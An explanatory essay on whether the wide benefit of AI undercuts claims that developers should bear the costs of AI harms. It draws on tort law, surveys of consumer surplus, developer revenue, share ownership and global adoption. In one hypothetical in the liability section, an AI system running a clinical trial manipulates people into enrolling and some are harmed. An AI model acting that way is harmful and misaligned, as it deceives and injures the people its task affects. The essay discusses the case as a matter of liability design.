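# Does broad public benefit from AI defeat the claim that developers should bear its costs?

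## What is the claim against AI developers, and what is the objection to it?

The benefit-burden principle is the idea that those who benefit from a risky activity should bear the costs of the harm it causes. Lawyers and philosophers use it to explain why a business should sometimes pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. People who want AI developers (the companies that train and release artificial intelligence systems) to pay for the harm and danger their products create often rely on the same principle, arguing that the companies should pay because they profit. Critics respond with the public-benefit objection. They say that many others also gain, including users, customers of firms that use AI, and possibly patients who get a new drug sooner because AI helped to find it. If nearly everyone benefits, they argue, the principle gives nobody a special claim against developers.

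The dispute had reached legislatures and courts by 2026. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote a post calling for AI companies to be made "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do", which Marcus endorsed in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026). In October, a House Democrat put forward draft legislation that would make it easier for people to sue developers, as Grande reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists early lawsuits already before the American courts, including some over suicides that families blame on chatbots.

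### Negligence, strict liability and a flying stone

Suppose a builder uses dynamite to clear rock for the foundations of a block of flats. The crew warns the street, covers the charge with heavy mats and uses no more explosive than the job needs, but a stone flies over the fence and breaks a neighbour's arm. If the law leaves things as they are, the neighbour bears the whole cost of the injury, including lost wages, and the builder keeps the whole profit on the flats. That looks unfair even though nobody on the crew did anything wrong. According to the benefit-burden principle, it is unfair because the builder chose to blast for its own gain, and the neighbour was injured without sharing in that gain.

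Two rules of tort law, the law under which injured people sue those who injured them, give opposite results here. Under negligence, people pay only if their failure to take reasonable care caused the harm, so the neighbour gets nothing. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm their activity causes even if they took reasonable care, so the builder pays. American courts apply strict liability to a short list of activities, and blasting is the standard example. Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, a chapter for law students, reprints the reasoning from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often use. The Restatement's reasons are that people who blast do so for their own benefit and almost certainly know the danger, that care cannot remove the danger, and that the victim is typically a bystander who owns property nearby.

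Negligence law demands less than it seems to, because courts examine only some of a defendant's choices. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others on the road. Weil expects courts to be just as narrow in AI cases. A developer that ran the standard tests before release would probably owe nothing if a criminal then got round the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, even if the company's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. According to Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, negligence is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. No state's courts have settled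 whether software counts as a product, which would make it subject to the partly stricter rules for defective goods.

Enterprise liability is strict liability for businesses. A firm pays for the harms characteristic of its activity, so that the cost spreads to those who benefit. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, traces it to the workers' compensation laws that England and the United States passed around 1900, which made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Keating starts from the accidents that happen despite due care. A firm that blasts for thirty years will eventually hurt somebody, and such injuries are part of the long-run cost of blasting. Negligence law leaves that cost with the injured neighbours, while enterprise liability makes the business pay it.

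The choice of rule also affects what businesses decide to do, which Abbas illustrates with invented figures in *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility*. A drilling company is considering fracking, which forces fluid into deep rock to release oil and gas and can cause earthquakes even when the crew is careful. The company ranks projects by their Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. If the company owns the land around the well, it would have to repair its own buildings, so it expects a return of 8 per cent with a variability of 6. Government bonds return 2 per cent, so the ratio is (8 − 2)/6 = 1, which is too low for the company to drill. If other people own the land, the company owes them nothing under negligence, provided it has taken precautions. Its expected return rises to 10 per cent and the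 variability falls to 4, so the ratio becomes (10 − 2)/4 = 2 and the company drills.

The ground shakes just as much in both cases. All of the improvement comes from leaving the damage with the neighbours, and Abbas concludes that a company that does this uses them as a mere means to its own profit. The gap may be much smaller in real projects.

### Payment after harm, and payment for exposure

People who apply the principle to AI developers make two claims that are easy to confuse. The compensation claim is that developers should pay the people their systems have harmed. A person about whom a chatbot invents a crime may have this claim even though no catastrophe is involved. The exposure claim is that developers who expose the public to a risk of catastrophe owe even unharmed people something now, whether that is money, a share in the gains, a say in decisions or better protection. A person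 who lives through twenty dangerous years unharmed has, at most, this second claim. Lawyers and economists would call the compensation claim ex post, because it arises after the harm, and the exposure claim ex ante, because it arises before anyone knows who will be harmed.

The exposure claim matters because there are limits to what compensation can cover. Weil points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a smaller disaster might still leave no working courts. A system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, and a company certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to limit the damage any further. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages whenever a small harm shows that a far larger one nearly happened. For example, if an AI system running a clinical trial couldn't find enough willing volunteers and manipulated people into joining, and some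 of them suffered terrible side effects, the company would pay them for their injuries, plus a further sum for having risked a harm too large to insure. The size of disaster this remedy can address depends on how often such smaller harms occur. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address a disaster 1,000 times larger than the largest insurable one. By the same arithmetic, the limit falls to ten times larger if there are only ten.

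Under that scheme developers pay for risk, but the money goes only to the few people hurt in the near miss. Everyone else who faced the danger gets nothing, except perhaps more careful developers. Advocacy groups came closer to the full exposure claim in late 2026, when they asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from developing and releasing new models. Phil Aroneanu, who directs one of the groups, called for a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future", according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. He objected more to a few billionaires making the decisions than to unfair payment. Still, people would get a stake if running a risk earned them a share of the gains.

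Much of the support for AI liability rests on neither claim. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) gives the usual argument from incentives, that a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for risks and build protections before release. Weil's main argument is also about incentives. It doesn't depend on who benefits, so it would apply even to a developer that gave its model away and made no money. Even if the public-benefit objection completely defeated the benefit-burden principle, the argument from incentives would stand unless the objector could also show that the incentive does more harm than good.

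### Who has to pay, the one who profits or everyone who gains?

Writers who state the benefit-burden principle tend to shift between two readings of it. Keating's maxim for enterprise liability assigns the cost of accidents to "those who profit from the imposition of risk". A few lines earlier, though, he states the underlying idea of fairness as a presumption that the costs fall on those who benefit, which is a much larger group. On the narrow reading, the builder pays the neighbour's hospital bill out of its profit on the flats. On the wide reading, everyone who benefits shares the cost, so the builder pays the bill and then charges slightly more for each flat to spread the cost among the people who get homes.

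Courts have relied on the wide reading. Keating cites *Fruit v. Schreiner* (1972), in which an Alaskan court explained an employer's liability for its employees as a way to "distribute the burden among those benefited by the enterprise", quoting a 1923 law review article. He also cites *Mary M. v. City of Los Angeles* (1991), in which the Supreme Court of California held that the community should bear the costs of police abuse because it benefits substantially from lawful policing. A city makes no profit from its police, so only the wide reading can explain why the city should pay.

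Weil and Abbas both end up using the wide reading when they discuss prices. Weil expects customers to pay part of the cost of AI liability through higher prices. Abbas argues that when an industry is risky but vital, its beneficiaries should have to pay in full for what they get, and some of that money should go to the victims.

### The objection in steps

Set out as premises, the public-benefit objection goes like this:

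1. The benefit-burden principle gives people a claim against an AI developer because the developer takes the benefit while other people carry the risk.
2. In fact nearly everyone benefits from AI, including the people who carry the risk.
3. So AI does not divide the world into developers who gain and other people who only carry risk.
4. So the principle gives the people who carry the risk no claim against the developer.

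The argument needs the narrow reading that Premise 1 states. On the wide reading, everyone who benefits should bear some of the costs, so if nearly everyone benefits, nearly everyone should bear some of them. That supports spreading the loss rather than leaving it on the person it happened to hit. Suppose an AI system does $1 million of damage to one person, and a million people, including the victim, benefit equally from the system. If the beneficiaries share the loss, each pays a dollar. If the loss stays where it fell, the victim bears all of it and the others pay nothing, contrary to the wide reading.

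Premise 2 does not by itself defeat even the narrow reading, because a developer could still make a great deal of money if the premise is true. But the premise rules out a company enriching itself at the expense of people who get nothing in return, and much of the principle's appeal came from imagining such a company.

The objection is stronger against the exposure claim than against the compensation claim. Before any harm has happened, the objector says, the people who benefit from AI are the same people who bear its risks. Collecting a dollar from each of them and then giving each a dollar achieves nothing. Anyone who makes the exposure claim therefore has to show that the benefits or the risks are unequal.

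### Four versions of the objection

The fact that nearly everyone benefits from AI could matter for four different reasons, and objectors rarely say which one they mean. One is that the harmed person has already been compensated through cheaper services, better medicine and a richer country. This repayment version is the boldest of the four, because it would defeat a compensation claim from a person with a real and provable injury. It depends on whether a share in the general gain can count as payment for one person's particular loss. It also requires that the harmed person has had a decent share, so it matters who gains little from AI while bearing some of its costs.

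The small-share version of the objection concerns how much of AI's benefit developers keep. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. If most of the value of AI is consumer surplus, a developer that pays for all the harm is paying on behalf of users who received most of the benefit. The relevant evidence is how the gains from AI divide among users, developers and shareholders.

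People who argue from broad benefit in public usually make the deterrence argument, that developers who have to pay will hold back technology that mostly helps other people. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, warned in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that software had driven American growth for two decades and that tort liability "could bring that dynamism to a dramatic halt". OpenAI made a similar argument in the spring of 2026 about an Illinois bill, SB 3444. According to Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, the bill would exempt developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, if they had a public safety plan and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Jamie Radice, a spokesperson for OpenAI, said in a statement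 carried by PPC Land that such an approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while "still allowing this technology to get into the hands of the people and businesses" of Illinois. Anthropic, a rival developer, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

Public benefit is usually given as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, but the Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further. Under the bill, a developer whose ordinary carelessness led to a hundred deaths would pay nothing, even though it would be liable under a negligence rule. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

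Ramakrishnan's case is more careful. He wants to keep and extend negligence liability, and he calls for government regulation before harm occurs, but he worries about strict liability for misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a complete novice learns enough from it to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. If developers were strictly liable for whatever their models made possible, the company would owe the money simply because it had released a model that teaches well. Courts do not treat other sellers that way. They have held, for instance, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. Ramakrishnan fears that such a rule would lead developers to withhold powerful functions that would benefit a great many people, including people who never bought anything.

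Weil replies that if the benefits of fast AI development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace, and that liability will slow development only once the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want caution. Abbas similarly argues that if drilling produces something worth more to society than its price, it can bear a higher price. This argument works for benefits that customers pay for, but it is much weaker for the benefits Ramakrishnan has in mind, which spill over to everyone else, because a company cannot charge people who never buy from it. Abbas partly recognizes this problem and suggests that governments could help buyers with tax rebates. How serious the problem is depends on how much of AI's value goes to people other than the buyers. Earlier industries offer some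 evidence, because courts and legislatures have had to decide what to do when a dangerous activity served the public, and therefore who should pay for the harm if everyone gains.

The expected-gain version of the objection targets the exposure claim. Suppose that access to AI is worth an amount G to a person over a lifetime, and that AI also brings a probability p of a loss L. If G is larger than p × L, the person comes out ahead on average. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $500, and a good AI tutor might easily be worth more than that. On this view, a developer owes nothing to people who can expect to gain overall. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on whether each exposed person really does gain on average, and on what follows if they do. It also depends on consent, because many of the people exposed are foreigners or people who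 use no AI products, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

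## How are the gains from AI divided between users, developers and shareholders?

The small-share version of the objection depends on how much of AI's value goes to users and how much developers keep. Sales figures don't show this split, because most people who use chatbots pay nothing for them. Consumer surplus, the most someone would pay for a product minus its price, includes the value that sales figures miss. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a $20 subscription has a surplus of $10 a month. If the chatbot were free, the surplus would be $30, and none of it would appear in any company's accounts.

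### What would people want in exchange for giving up AI?

The main estimate comes from *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which is based on surveys of about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. The researchers screened out anyone who had never used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, so the results describe users only. They asked everyone else whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month from the next morning in exchange for a sum of money, drawn at random for each person from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

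Economists call the smallest sum a person would take to give up a product their willingness to accept. This sum already accounts for the product's price. Nguyen points out in *What is generative AI worth?*, the lab's web page for tracking the results, that a subscriber who gives up a chatbot also stops paying for it and will take that saving into account when naming a sum.

A single answer reveals very little. A person who refuses $20 values a month of AI at more than $20, but that could mean $21 or $2,000. With more than 250 people facing each sum, though, the researchers could see how the share who accept rises as the offer rises, and they fitted a smooth curve to those shares:

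Pr(accept) = Λ(α + β ln p)

Here p is the sum offered and Λ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the α and β that made the curve fit the answers most closely. The median is the sum that half of users would accept. At that sum α + β ln p equals zero, so the median is exp(−α/β).

Each dollar of value adds to the mean in proportion to the share of users who would refuse that amount. If 50 per cent of users would refuse $10, the tenth dollar adds about 50 cents, and if 29 per cent would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds about 29 cents. Adding up these contributions from $0 to $500 gives the mean, which is the area under the curve of refusals. The researchers then multiplied the mean by the number of American users and by 12 to get a yearly total.

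The mean surplus per user rose from $98 a month in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.39 to about $11.40. The team used a separate national survey of AI adoption to estimate the number of users, at 98.8 million in July 2025 and 115.3 million in March 2026. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by 12 months gives a yearly surplus of about $116 billion in 2025 and about $172 billion in 2026.

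Nguyen's update for July 2026 puts the total at $183 billion. Of the $56 billion rise between the first two surveys, about $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more, about $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the two effects combined. Between March and July 2026, however, the value per user fell slightly, and all the growth came from more people using AI.

### Why the average is eleven times the median

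In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about the price of lunch. The average amount users would have required was much higher, at $124.50, because a minority valued the tools very highly.

The fitted curve has only two unknowns, so anyone can recover it from the published median and mean. It implies that roughly 51 per cent of users would refuse $10 to give up AI for a month, 29 per cent would refuse $100 and 18 per cent would refuse $500. Nearly half of the $124.50 mean comes from the range between $200 and $500, where fewer than a quarter of users would still refuse. The total therefore depends heavily on people for whom AI is worth hundreds of dollars a month. The pattern was even more lopsided in a small survey in late 2024. The median was 52 cents, but two members of the team put the year's surplus at $97 billion in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal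 Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*.

How often people use AI best predicts how much they say they value it. With other differences held constant, the median regular user valued it at $36.90 a month more than the median infrequent user. People who used it for work valued it at $9.10 more than people who did not, men at $9.40 more than women, and Asian respondents at $19.40 more than white ones. Paying for a subscription added only $2.90. Income made little difference, and having a college degree or living in a rural area made no clear difference. So heavy users gain the most from using AI, and they are not especially rich.

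That weakens the objection as it applies to individuals. If the survey is right, users as a group have received $183 billion, but half of them would have given up their share for a small sum. A developer that cites the total in response to a particular user's claim for compensation would be relying on value that mostly went to other people.

### How far to trust the total

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when no money changes hands. The team accept that this may make their figures less accurate. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its users probably use AI more than average. The team reduce that problem by taking the number of AI users from the separate adoption survey, but Prolific's users may also value the tools more than other users do.

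Some of the errors push the estimate down. The team valued a month of AI at exactly $500 for the 12 per cent of respondents who refused that sum. Multiplying the monthly value by 12 may also be too little, because people may find it much harder to go without AI for a year than for a month. The user count leaves out everyone over 64. However, the fitted curve has 18 per cent of users refusing $500 when only 12 per cent did, which suggests that it is too high in the range that contributes most to the average.

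The growth between the two surveys is less certain than the level, because the 2025 total uses an adoption rate of 48 per cent from early that year. In the same adoption survey, the rate had reached 55 per cent by August. With a rate of 54 per cent in July 2025, the 2025 total would be about $131 billion, and the rise to March 2026 would be about a third instead of nearly a half.

Part of the measured surplus can also be only the value of not falling behind, which better surveying would not fix. Suppose two people apply for the same job and both use a chatbot to polish their applications. Each would want a good deal of money to stop while the other carried on, so the survey would record a surplus for both. But if both stopped, neither would lose any advantage. The $183 billion estimate does not account for such effects, or for any other cost or benefit to people other than the respondent.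 It leaves out lost expertise, addictive use and faster scientific discoveries. It is therefore what users think they gain before any harm is subtracted, and it covers only the United States.

Even so, only a very large error would make the surplus small. If the true average were a quarter of what people said, American users would still gain about $46 billion a year.

### What do the developers take in?

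Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with revenue of $14.2 billion, about a twelfth as much, and infer that users get most of the gains. They describe the $14.2 billion as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025, excluding sales to businesses. But the source in their footnote is a forecast by Gartner (2025), a market research firm, of all worldwide spending on generative AI models that year, including spending by organisations. A year later Gartner (2026) put the 2025 figure at about $13 billion and forecast about $28 billion for 2026.

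Those sums now look far too small to represent the industry's income. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and another $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). One company therefore took in about $33 billion in nine months, more than Gartner forecast for the whole world for the full year. Either Gartner counts something much narrower than developer revenue or its forecast was badly wrong.

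Anthropic's figures come from the documents it had to file before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures are less certain. It told investors that its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's Ukrainian-language report *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. A few weeks earlier, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, had put its revenue at close to $70 billion a year. Revenue of $10 billion a quarter is only $40 billion a year, so the higher figure probably projects a single good month forward. OpenAI's valuation is also unconfirmed. The Rio Times, in *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026), found no written statement from OpenAI on the reported $1.25 trillion, and the last figure the company announced was $852 billion in March.

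Operating profit, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, shows what a developer keeps better than revenue does. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO priced at $70-$78 per share, roadshow launched for public listing* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
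| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating result, same quarter | loss of $567 million | loss of $10.9 billion, before $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Valuation, November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion, counting share options | $1.25 trillion |
| Status of the figures | company filings and the price of the shares sold | press reports, unconfirmed |

At the third quarter's pace, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year. The $183 billion of surplus is less than twice that, instead of twelve times revenue. But both ratios compare worldwide revenue with American surplus. Much of the revenue also comes from businesses, and a survey of individuals cannot measure what those firms gain. For example, an employee who would give up a chatbot for $20 may be saving her employer thousands of dollars by using it. Anthropic alone has 11,900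 customers that each pay it at least $100,000 a year.

The operating results are better evidence for the objector than the Gartner forecast. In the third quarter, both developers spent more on running their businesses than their customers paid them, and OpenAI spent about twice what its customers paid. Neither developer kept any of the value as operating profit that quarter, and investors paid for part of what users enjoyed. According to Interfax-Ukraine, only 8.5 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay.

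Most of a developer's spending, particularly on computing, is income for other companies. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, Khaleej Times reported. It has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The cloud companies also keep a fee on the Claude subscriptions they resell, and these sales brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Developers can therefore keep little of the gains while the cloud companies that supply them do very well.

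### Do innovators usually keep so little?

The objector can also appeal to history. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of new technology in US businesses outside farming since the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* Their share was about 7 per cent at first and shrank as their advantage wore off. The rest of the value reached customers through lower prices and better products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues round the figure to 3 per cent and think their own results fit the same pattern.

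Nordhaus asked what investors would have had to believe to justify the prices of new internet and computer companies during the technology share boom of the late 1990s. In his example, productivity growth in those industries suddenly rises from 5 to 15 per cent a year, which at first adds about $75 billion a year to society's gains. If the companies could keep 90 per cent of those gains, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Historically, however, innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the gains from their innovations.

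Anthropic and OpenAI are together valued at about $2.75 trillion. If they kept only 2.2 per cent of the value they create, the share Nordhaus found for innovators, their AI would have to be worth $125 trillion to society to justify those valuations, or roughly four years of US economic output. If they kept 20 per cent, it would have to be worth about $14 trillion. The calculation is rough because Nordhaus counted only profit beyond an ordinary return on investment, while a company's value also includes that ordinary return. Still, investors who pay these prices must expect either an enormous total gain or a share for developers much larger than Nordhaus found.

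There are reasons to expect the historical pattern to hold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value AI more than people who used one. We would expect both results if ordinary users saw the products as near substitutes. Companies that sell near substitutes usually compete on price until little profit is left.

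But Nordhaus's estimate is an average over half a century and thousands of industries, and individual industries can differ from it. Because AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars to supply, the market may have room for only a few suppliers, which could keep prices high. Growth in Anthropic's revenue also suggests that some customers will pay a great deal. Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to doubt that developers will keep most of the value of AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they will keep as little as 2 per cent.

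### Who owns the companies?

Critics of the industry reply that the survey covers the wrong people, because the biggest winners own shares. At the $83 price of Anthropic's public share sale, Amazon's 14.6 per cent of the company was worth about $161 billion and Google's 13.4 per cent about $147 billion. Lichtenberg calculates that the two had invested about $51 billion between them, which gives a paper gain of roughly $260 billion. That is more than the combined surplus of all AI users in the United States for a year.

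The investment firm Menlo Ventures, another early backer, put in about $1 billion and held a stake reportedly worth $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion shares and options, judging by the table in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the sale price, that comes to about $141 billion, or $20 billion each.

Ordinary investors got much less. The company and its founders sold 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026), about 7 per cent of the total. According to Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, the company wanted to sell 15 to 20 per cent of the shares on offer to individuals who buy through brokers. If it did, they ended up with 1.1 to 1.5 per cent of Anthropic. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must weigh the interests of people its conduct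 affects as well as those of its shareholders, but that duty gives the people affected no share of the profits.

OpenAI's ownership is a little different because part of it is charitable. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it announced that a nonprofit foundation would hold about 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Later fundraising has brought in new owners and reduced those percentages. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined in the autumn.

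Many Americans own parts of Amazon, Google or Microsoft through a pension or a fund, so some of these gains reach them, but unevenly. According to the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth for 2025, the richest 1 per cent of American households held about half of all household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the richest 10 per cent held nearly nine tenths. The poorer half held about 1 per cent. These figures exclude shares in workplace pension plans, which more people hold, but including them would not raise the poorer half's portion much.

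If American households owned all of Anthropic and OpenAI, together worth $2.75 trillion, in those proportions, the poorer half would have about $27 billion, a one-time gain of a little over $400 per household. The richest 1 per cent would have about $1.4 trillion, or around $1 million per household. The poorer half must actually have less than $27 billion, because founders, investment firms and foreign funds own so much of both companies. The median user valued AI at about $137 a year, so three or four years of using a chatbot are worth as much to a typical user as the shares would be to a household in the poorer half. For rich households, the shares are worth far more than using a chatbot.

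### A share price is a bet on later years

The $260 billion and the $183 billion measure different things. The surplus is what users enjoy in one year. A share price is what investors will pay now for all the profit they expect the company to make. A common rule of thumb values a company by dividing next year's expected profit by the return investors demand minus the rate at which they expect profit to grow. If investors want 8 per cent a year and expect profit to grow by 3 per cent, the company is worth 20 times its profit (1/0.05). By that rule, Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation requires a profit of $75 billion a year, which is more than the $68 billion of revenue it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Investors evidently expect many years of very fast growth before growth slows.

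A fairer comparison values the users' gains in the same way. A surplus of $183 billion a year that also grew by 3 per cent would be worth 20 times as much, or about $3.7 trillion. On that basis, American users' gains alone exceed the $2.75 trillion combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison cannot establish who gains most overall, because it leaves out users in other countries and the owners of chipmakers, cloud companies and rival developers. But the two shareholders' paper gain looks larger than the users' gains only because it combines decades of expected gains in one figure.

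Shareholders in AI developers may not profit. WGCU reported that the Nasdaq, the American exchange where most technology companies list, had fallen by more than 11 per cent between early October and the day Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for less. "Much of that success is already reflected in the price," the investor Varun Datta said of Anthropic in *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). If he is right, people who bought early have already received most of the gains from Anthropic's future success, and someone who bought in November 2026 will gain only if the company does better than investors expect.

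Share prices also leave out any harm that investors do not expect the company to pay for. Abbas's drilling company was worth more to its owners when drilling damaged the neighbours' houses than when it damaged their own. Likewise, investors who think courts will not make developers pay for AI accidents will offer more for the shares. Some unknown part of the $2.75 trillion may reflect costs that other people will bear.

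### Will AI shift income from workers to owners?

Economists who expect shareholders to win in the long run have an argument that does not depend on any company's share price. A country's income goes either to people who work, as wages, or to people who own things, as profit, interest and rent. Economists call the second part capital's share, and in rich countries it has usually been somewhere between a third and two fifths. Whether AI raises it depends largely on how easily machines can take the place of workers. In the textbook model,

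capital's income / workers' income = A × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, A is a constant, and σ measures how easily firms can substitute one for the other. Suppose capital starts with 40 per cent of income, a ratio of 2 to 3, and the amount of capital per worker then grows fourfold. If σ is 2, the ratio doubles to 4 to 3 and capital's share rises to 57 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls to 1 to 6 and capital's share drops to 14 per cent.

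When each machine needs a person to run it, adding machines makes workers scarce and pushes up wages. Owners of machines that run without people can keep adding them without bidding for workers. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that advanced AI and robots would make people unnecessary for running machines. Most income would then go to whoever owned the machines, and the current owners would keep pulling further ahead.

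On the other side, Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) estimated σ for American manufacturing at between 0.5 and 0.7, well below 1, the level above which extra capital raises capital's share. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) pointed out that automation also changes what people spend money on. As machines make some things cheap, people spend more of their money on things that still need a human being, such as nursing or live music, so capital's share can stay steady even as machines take over more jobs. Trammell and Patel can answer that the past evidence comes from machines that could not think, and that an AI able to do every job would leave nothing scarce for people to sell. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will leave important work that only people can do or that customers insist on getting from people, which surveys of today's chatbot users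 cannot settle.

Even if Trammell and Patel are right that owners of capital will gain most, those owners are a much larger group than AI developers. The income could go to people who own land, power stations, chip factories or data centres, while competition keeps developers' profits low. Their argument gives a reason to tax wealth, but it isn't enough to justify making AI developers in particular pay for harm.

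### The division so far, and the division to come

The evidence supports the claim that users in the United States, as a group, gained more from individual use of AI between 2024 and 2026 than developers earned. Because developers made operating losses, this conclusion is fairly safe even if the survey exaggerates users' gains a good deal. Most users did not gain much, however, as the median gain was about $11 a month. Nor does the evidence show that users gained more than all the industry's suppliers and owners combined. Those who say shareholders gain most are right that a few early investors and founders have made large fortunes, at least on paper. Whether shareholders will gain most across society as a whole over the coming decades can only be forecast for now.

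The small-share version is strongest, then, as a description of the first few years. But a developer's current losses are a poor excuse for not paying. A builder who blasts rock for a block of flats does it in the hope of profit, and if the flats sell badly he still owes the neighbour whose arm the blast broke. Anthropic and OpenAI have persuaded investors to value them at $2.75 trillion because of the profits they hope to make. If the benefit-burden principle applies to what someone stood to gain when they took the risk, the developers stood to gain a great deal. If it applies only to profit already made, a company could reduce or escape its obligations to the people it harmed by charging too little and spending heavily on growth.

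## Which people gain little from AI while bearing some of its costs?

To answer the public-benefit objection, a critic needs to find people who bear a cost or a risk from AI and get little or nothing in return. Showing that the gains are unequal is not enough. Anthropic's founders have gained far more than a typical chatbot user, but both have gained.

These people are hard to identify, because the same person must both gain little from AI and bear some of its costs. A herder in Chad who has never been online gets nothing from chatbots, but he may not bear any costs from AI yet either. A graduate in Chicago who can't find a first job because firms have given the work to AI does bear a cost, but she may use a chatbot every day. The herder shares any risk of a worldwide catastrophe, such as a pandemic that somebody engineers with a model's help. Experts disagree greatly about the size of that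 risk, so the costs people already bear are better evidence.

### Four in five people of working age do not use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who use generative AI. It starts from anonymous usage data from its own products, then adjusts for people who use other companies' devices or have no internet connection. EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that the world figure was 18.8 per cent in June 2026, up from 17.8 per cent three months earlier. It was 28.8 per cent in the Global North (the richer countries) and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. By this estimate, more than four billion people of working age did not use generative AI.

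*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI use rises strongly with a country's income. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* adds that use drops sharply where income per head is below $20,000 a year, and is under 10 per cent in some of the poorest countries of Africa and Asia. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text for training models, use is lower than income and internet access would predict. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found a similar pattern when it compared each country's share of the use of its chatbot, Claude, with the country's share of the world's working-age people. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, and Nigeria used it a fifth as much as predicted.

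Microsoft's figures probably miss some users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that data are limited for Russia, Iran and parts of China. China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so if actual use there were 20 percentage points higher than Microsoft estimates, the world figure would rise by three or four points. More than three quarters of people would still not be using AI.

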